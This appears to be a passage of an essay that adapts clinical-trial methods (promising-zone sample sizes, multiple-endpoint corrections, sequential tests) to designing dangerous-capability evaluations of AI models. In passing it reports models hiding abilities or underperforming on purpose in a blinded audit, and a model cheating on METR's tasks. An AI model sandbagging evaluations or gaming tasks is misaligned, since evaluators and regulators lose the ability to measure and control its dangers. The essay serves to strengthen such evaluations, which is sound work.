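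Jennison and Turnbull (2015), in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, found that the largest gains in power per added patient often lie outside the zone allowed by the conventional test. It was more efficient to make moderate increases over a wider range of results. They suggest choosing the total size, n, to maximise

(conditional power with n patients) − γ(n − 442)

where γ is the amount of power that would justify one more patient. They calculate conditional power for an effect of 1.6 points rather than for the interim estimate, and fix the weights of the two stages in advance. No other rule with the same power at 1.6 points uses fewer patients on average at that effect.

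A group-sequential trial also beats Mehta and Pocock's promising-zone design here, matching its power with fewer patients on average whatever the true effect. Its maximum is fixed in advance at 514 patients, and it stops after the first 208 results if the z-score is at least 2.54 or at most 0.12. When the true effect is 1.6 points, it needs about 491 patients on average, against 499. The saving is small because another 208 patients have enrolled by the interim look but don't have outcomes yet. If outcomes were immediate, the average would fall to about 442. Evaluators are closer to having immediate outcomes, since most attempts finish within hours.

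Mehta and Pocock considered such comparisons "of limited practical value for sponsors of industry trials". A small company may be unable to promise 514 patients at the start but able to raise money for more patients once the results look promising. Edwards and colleagues record Turnbull's worry that a company could abuse this by planning a small trial around an unrealistically large effect, then asking investors for more money when the real effect turns out smaller.

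In *Optimal promising zone designs* (2019), Hsiao, Liu and Mehta accept Jennison and Turnbull's method as the gold standard for overall power. They also calculate conditional power for the smallest worthwhile effect instead of the interim estimate. But they add patients only if doing so raises conditional power to at least 80%, and they show that their design has the best overall power among designs that meet this condition.

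Hsiao and colleagues give the example of a pancreatic cancer trial that can grow from 280 to 420 events, meaning deaths or cases in which the cancer has worsened. At the weakest interim result for which they would add events, the extra events raise conditional power from 55% to 80%. Jennison and Turnbull's rule starts adding events at weaker interim results, where the increase is only from 16% to 39%. Their rule has 2 to 3 percentage points more overall power, but Hsiao and colleagues think most sponsors would refuse to pay for a trial that would still probably fail. They suggest that a large company with many trials might take that risk, while a company with a single drug might not.

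A regulator that relies on evaluations of many models is more like the large company. It should care how many dangerous models the whole procedure misses, even if most of the extra work on low-scoring models finds nothing.

### An escalation rule for elicitation

Suppose evaluators copy the three zones for the practice network, where a 10% success rate is dangerous and 1% is negligible. They make 50 valid attempts with the simple prompt:

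| Successes in 50 attempts | Zone | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Unfavourable | Stop and report the capability as absent |
| 2 to 4 | Near the threshold | Escalate |
| 5 or more | Favourable | Check the transcripts and report it as present |

If the score is near the threshold, they escalate in a stated order:

1. Make 100 more attempts with the same configuration.
2. Make 100 attempts with a larger token budget.
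3. Fine-tune the model on separate tasks and make another 100 attempts.

They report the capability as present if at least five attempts succeed at any step. If all three steps fail, they report it as absent for the configurations they tried. The easiest work comes first, and the extra attempts also show whether the first score was luck. The later steps matter because a model with a true success rate of 5% may need only a little help to reach 10%.

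The evaluators score each step only on its own attempts, because they chose to escalate after seeing the earlier score. If the simple prompt's true success rate is 10%, they miss the capability at most 4.3% of the time, with 3.4 percentage points of that coming from the first 50 attempts. If every configuration has a true success rate of 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1%.

Jennison and Turnbull's criticism applies mainly to the first step. If evaluators only want to know the simple prompt's success rate, they should set a maximum number of attempts at the start and use a sequential test, such as Wald's. The zones are more useful for choosing between kinds of effort, since evaluators can't use a sequential boundary for one configuration to decide when to fine-tune the model.

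Evaluators need to write down the zone boundaries, the order of steps, the number of attempts and the new token budget before they see any scores. They should also specify the fine-tuning data and procedure, and what counts as a valid attempt. Trial investigators often report such details poorly. Edwards and colleagues found 30 trials that used the promising zone, but nine did not report a maximum sample size and only eight papers gave the zone's limits. Seven of the 15 completed trials had increased their sample size.

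Advance commitments matter even more in elicitation, because a developer that wants to release its model benefits from a score below the zone and can get one by eliciting poorly. The written steps should therefore be a minimum. Evaluators should be allowed to fine-tune early if the transcripts suggest it would help, but not to skip fine-tuning.

### When the score is near zero

The rule's main weakness is the unfavourable zone. The simple prompt succeeds about 1% of the time on the practice network, so 50 attempts have a 91% chance of producing at most one success. The evaluators then stop without trying the scaffold that succeeds 15% of the time. If the model refuses every attempt or hides its ability completely, they always stop.

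Adding no patients in this zone makes more sense in a trial, where further patients would take the same drug. On the practice network, the problem is the method, and even 150 attempts with the simple prompt would produce only one or two successes on average. The escalation list therefore starts with the wrong step for these models.

One correction is to require a minimum level of effort on every model before assigning a zone. On the practice network, evaluators could make 50 valid attempts with each of three methods: the simple prompt, the best scaffold already available, and a short fine-tuning run on correct demonstrations. All three would have a token budget large enough for the length of the task. The best of the three scores would determine the zone.

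The table below compares this rule with the original for five invented models. It shows the chance that evaluators stop in the unfavourable zone and report that the capability is absent, assuming attempts are independent.

| Model | Success rates (prompt, scaffold, fine-tuned) | Original rule | With minimum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly capable | 10%, 10%, 10% | 3.4% | Under 0.01% |
| Needs the scaffold | 1%, 15%, 1% | 91% | 0.2% |
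| Needs fine-tuning | 0%, 0%, 10% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Needs a method nobody has built | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Not capable | 1%, 1%, 1% | 91% | 75% |

The minimum effort nearly eliminates early misses for the second model and greatly reduces them for the third. It also raises the share of harmless models that go on to further work from 9% to 25%, because each has three chances to score at least two successes. The 150 attempts cost about $1,500, plus the engineers' time, at the average of $10 per attempt that AISI reported for its hacking tasks. This seems a reasonable price for finding the second and third kinds of model.

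Taylor and colleagues' blinded audit is a small real test. The team cleared one underperforming model, Cedar, before trying fine-tuning, and never fine-tuned the other, Oak, on the hacking tasks where it was holding back. A required minimum that included fine-tuning on every type of task would have covered both. But these are only two models, and the researchers had built the hidden abilities. A better test would apply both rules to many password-locked and incapable models, without telling the evaluators which were which.

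Evaluators can also use partial progress to assign a zone. If a model maps the practice network and takes over one machine in most attempts but never finishes the task, they could still treat it as near the threshold. Partial progress wouldn't help them place a model that refuses at the first step.

Neither correction catches the fourth model. But when a new method raises an earlier model's success rate from near zero to a dangerous level, evaluators should at least add that method to the minimum for every later model.

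## Deciding across many hazard tasks

The practice-network example covers only one hazard task, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a conclusion about every way it could be dangerous, from breaking into networks to helping with a weapon. If evaluators test each danger separately, they need a rule for combining the results. Trial investigators have the same problem when a drug could affect several outcomes, which they call endpoints.

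### One endpoint or all of them

The right rule depends on what counts as success. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a drug for burns that might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. Either effect would be valuable, so the trial succeeds if it shows at least one. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test, and its null hypothesis is that the drug affects neither endpoint.

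In one accepted design for migraine trials, the trial must show that the drug relieves both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. This is an intersection-union test, and its null hypothesis is that the drug fails on at least one of these endpoints.

The burn trial has two endpoints, so it has two chances to succeed by luck. If each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, two independent endpoints have about a 5% chance of at least one, and ten have about 22%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the total permitted chance of a false positive equally among the endpoints. With a total of 5% and two endpoints, each endpoint's p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the drug had no effect) must be below 2.5%.

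Sture Holm's procedure is less strict after the first success. Suppose the p-values are 2% for wound closure and 4% for scarring. Bonferroni's correction tests both against 2.5%, so the drug succeeds only on wound closure. Under Holm's procedure, investigators test the smaller p-value against 2.5%, and because it passes, they can test the other against the full 5%, so the drug succeeds on both.

Investigators can also rank endpoints by importance. In a gatekeeping procedure, they test a second group of endpoints only if the first group succeeds. Serial gatekeeping requires success on every endpoint in the first group, while parallel gatekeeping requires success on at least one.

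A strict testing order can force investigators to disregard a strong result. *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Tamhane and Dmitrienko, 2010) discusses trials of the heart drug carvedilol, which did not significantly improve the main outcome, patients' capacity for exercise. The combined results showed a highly significant effect on deaths, and statisticians disagreed about how to interpret it. One solution is a fallback procedure, which reserves some of the permitted error for later endpoints so that they can still be tested if the first one fails.

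Combining the endpoints into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide an effect on one of them. In a trial described in *Tetrodotoxin for Moderate to Severe Cancer-Related Pain*, the monitoring committee found at the first interim look that the combined endpoint was futile, though some of its parts might not be. After consulting the Canadian regulator, the investigators made pain relief a separate main endpoint. An average over hazard tasks can likewise hide a high success rate on one task. A model that never succeeds on 19 tasks but succeeds 60% of the time on the twentieth averages only 3%.

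### Twenty pathways to harm

Suppose a developer has 20 hazard tasks, each representing a separate pathway to serious harm. Its evaluators need to show the capability on only one task to report danger, as in the burn trial, but they must show that it is absent on all 20 to report safety, just as a migraine drug must succeed on both endpoints.

If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 64% chance of causing at least one. Bonferroni's correction lowers the chance for each task to 0.25%, which reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. Holm's procedure wouldn't change whether the evaluators report danger, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, but it could help them show which other pathways are open. They shouldn't test the tasks in a strict order, because if they found no evidence of danger on the first pathway, they would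 have to disregard clear evidence of it on the second.

A finding of safety needs no such correction, for the same reason that trying more elicitation methods doesn't make evaluators more likely to miss a capability. If the model has the capability on just one task, evaluators can clear the model only if that task's test misses the capability, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the model is dangerous on several tasks, they can clear it only if they miss the capability on every one.

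However, they will often fail to clear a harmless model. If they have a 90% chance of showing that a capability is absent when it is, they will show this for all 20 tasks only 12% of the time. To clear a harmless model 90% of the time, they need a chance of about 99.5% on each task. Tamhane and Dmitrienko note that other statisticians call this the reverse multiplicity problem. It affects even trials with two endpoints, where 80% power on each gives only 64% power on both if the endpoints are independent.

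Some statisticians have suggested compensating by allowing a slightly higher false positive rate, such as 6% or 7%, on each endpoint. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on outcomes that are all essential. Evaluators have the same reason not to relax their tests. If they allowed a 10% chance of a miss on each task, a model dangerous on only one pathway could have a 10% chance of being cleared.

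They can make more attempts instead. In the table, a success rate of 10% counts as dangerous on every task, and the model's true rate is a negligible 1%. In each row, the chance of missing a dangerous rate is below 5%.

| Attempts per task | Most successes allowed | Chance of clearing one task | Chance of clearing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 20% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 62% |
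| 76 | 3 | 99.3% | 86% |
| 89 | 4 | 99.8% | 96% |

Roughly tripling the number of attempts changes the outcome for a harmless model from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The largest design needs 1,780 attempts, which would cost about $18,000 at the $10 per attempt that AISI reported for its hacking tasks. This seems affordable for a developer, although many clinical trials could not recruit three times as many patients.

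### When results are correlated

These figures change if the test results tend to rise and fall together. The next table assumes the scores follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair of tasks.

| Correlation | At least one false alarm (5% per task) | All 20 absences shown (90% per task) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% |

Positive correlation reduces both problems. Bonferroni's correction still keeps false alarms below the limit, but it becomes stricter than necessary, as *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* shows for highly correlated endpoints.

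Endpoints in a trial are often correlated because they are measured in the same patients. Hazard tasks use separate attempts, so luck on one task usually doesn't affect the result on another. Evaluators should therefore plan with the figures for independent tests, even if a model that is good at one task tends to be good at the rest.

A fault shared across tasks is more dangerous than the table indicates. If the same broken tool or weak scaffold makes a capable model fail all 20 tasks, the evaluators will clear the model no matter how many attempts they make.

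### Stopping one task or the whole evaluation

*Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* (Schüler, Kieser and Rauch, 2017) describes a trial with one interim look that must show an effect on both endpoints. The investigators stop for success only if both results are strong enough, but they stop for futility if either is poor enough. Evaluators trying to show safety are in a similar position, because a single demonstrated capability makes that impossible.

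A good trial with two endpoints also has two chances to stop by mistake. Schüler and colleagues warn that stopping whenever the one-sided p-value is above 0.2 can end too many promising trials. For example, a trial with 90% power on each endpoint has about a 7% chance of crossing that boundary on each one at the halfway point, and a 14% chance of crossing it on at least one if the endpoints are independent. With 20 hazard tasks, evaluators should confirm an apparent success before they end the evaluation.

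Sequential tests usually let evaluators stop individual tasks much sooner than fixed designs do. Wald's sequential test, with targets of 5% for missed capabilities and 0.5% for false alarms, takes about 43 attempts on average when the true success rate is 1%. Twenty such tests would take about 860 attempts, less than half as many as the largest fixed design, and would still clear a harmless model at least 90% of the time.

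The evaluators can then move the remaining attempts to unresolved tasks, because Wald's test doesn't fix the number of attempts in advance. They may gain more by reassigning engineers to those tasks instead. If the engineers build a better scaffold for an unresolved task, they should also try it briefly on the tasks already closed.

KEYNOTE-048, a trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, also settled different questions at different times. It enrolled 882 patients with head and neck cancer and tested 14 hypotheses about two regimens, two outcomes and three overlapping groups of patients. The investigators initially gave some hypotheses a share of the permitted error, and when they confirmed one, they reassigned its share to others. According to Anderson and colleagues, the investigators confirmed five hypotheses at the second interim analysis and two more at the final analysis.

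Pembrolizumab improved survival in several comparisons, but none of the results for the time before the cancer worsened was significant. Anderson and colleagues caution that dropping patient groups early because of a substitute measure could have lost the survival findings for pembrolizumab given alone. Evaluators should be similarly careful about closing a hazard task because the model did badly on an easier task that seemed related.

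### What an early finding of danger leaves unknown

Once the evaluators show that one pathway is open, the developer has enough reason to withhold or restrict the model. But if the evaluators end the whole evaluation then, the developer won't know what else its safeguards have to cover. It might block network attacks and release the model with up to 19 pathways untested.

The first success also leaves the model's capability very uncertain. Three successes in 20 attempts are consistent with true rates from about 3% to 38%. A filter that stopped nine attacks in ten would reduce the lower rate to 0.3% but leave the higher one near 4%.

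An endpoint that counts only each patient's first event leaves out any later ones. In the kidney disease trial RENAAL, the main endpoint was the first occurrence of a doubling of creatinine in the blood (a sign of kidney damage), kidney failure or death. Of these first events, 52% were doublings, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who later died was counted only as a doubling. The FDA therefore recommends also analysing each type of event separately, including events that follow another type.

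Evaluators could apply parallel gatekeeping here. The first confirmed capability would trigger restrictions immediately and start a second stage, in which evaluators would test the other pathways and measure success rates more precisely, as long as they could do so safely.

### When harm needs every step

Some kinds of harm require a chain of steps. To steal data from a company, for example, a model might have to find a weakness, get in, gain administrator rights, reach the right machine and copy the files out. If every step is necessary, the model can't complete the attack alone more often than it can complete the hardest step, so a model that can't do one of the steps can't complete the attack alone.

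Evaluators then need to show that the model lacks the capability for only one step, which gives them several chances to clear a dangerous model by mistake. If they test all five steps with a 5% chance of a miss on each, a model that succeeds at exactly the dangerous rate on every step has up to a 23% chance of being cleared. Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of a miss to 1% per step, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to exclude a 10% success rate from 29 to 44. Evaluators could also choose one step beforehand and test only that one, which requires no correction.

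The real risk of a mistake is usually smaller. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the whole attack 10% of the time would succeed at each step about 63% of the time, and would be very unlikely to fail any one step 29 times in a row.

Most serious harms probably combine the two structures, with several pathways that each have several steps. Suppose the 20 tasks form four pathways of five steps each. Evaluators can report safety if they show that the model cannot do one necessary step in each pathway. If they choose those four steps in advance and have a 90% chance of detecting each true inability, they have a 66% chance of clearing a model that cannot do any of the four, compared with a 12% chance of showing inability on all 20 tasks. If all four pathways depend on the same step, a single test may be enough.

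### Missing steps and missing pathways

An attacker may not need the model for every step. One who can buy a stolen password, for example, doesn't need the model to find a way in. A step the model can't do therefore stops only attackers who can't do it themselves or get it done some other way.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a test task supports a claim of safety only if the model would need to be able to do that task to cause the harm. The claim would be undermined if the model could cause the harm in an unexpected way that didn't require the task. They think this assumption, like the assumption of adequate elicitation, is easier to justify for misuse by people, provided evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. A model acting on its own might succeed by methods no human would use. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks shows that models can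 find unexpected methods.

Evaluators can partly test whether a step is necessary. They could block it for a more capable model and see whether that model still completes the attack. They could also examine a random sample of successful attacks. If all 30 attacks in the sample used the step, evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar attacks avoid it. But a new model may find a route that none of those attackers used.

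It is even harder to know whether the list of pathways is complete. Two teams can check this roughly by making separate lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. If one team lists 20 pathways, the other 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are probably missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. If both teams rely on the same published attacks, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of missing pathways will be too low.

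Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may find pathways that people miss, which neither team could list. Evaluators can look for some of these by giving the model a harmful goal in a closed test environment without telling it which method to use.

They also propose that regulators require developers to state and justify such assumptions, and that outside experts review them. Developers would publish the assumptions unless doing so could give attackers ideas. Under their proposal, development should not continue if the justification was inadequate, even if the model had failed every test. For the 20 tasks, the developer would have to explain how it chose the pathways and justify any claim that a step is necessary.
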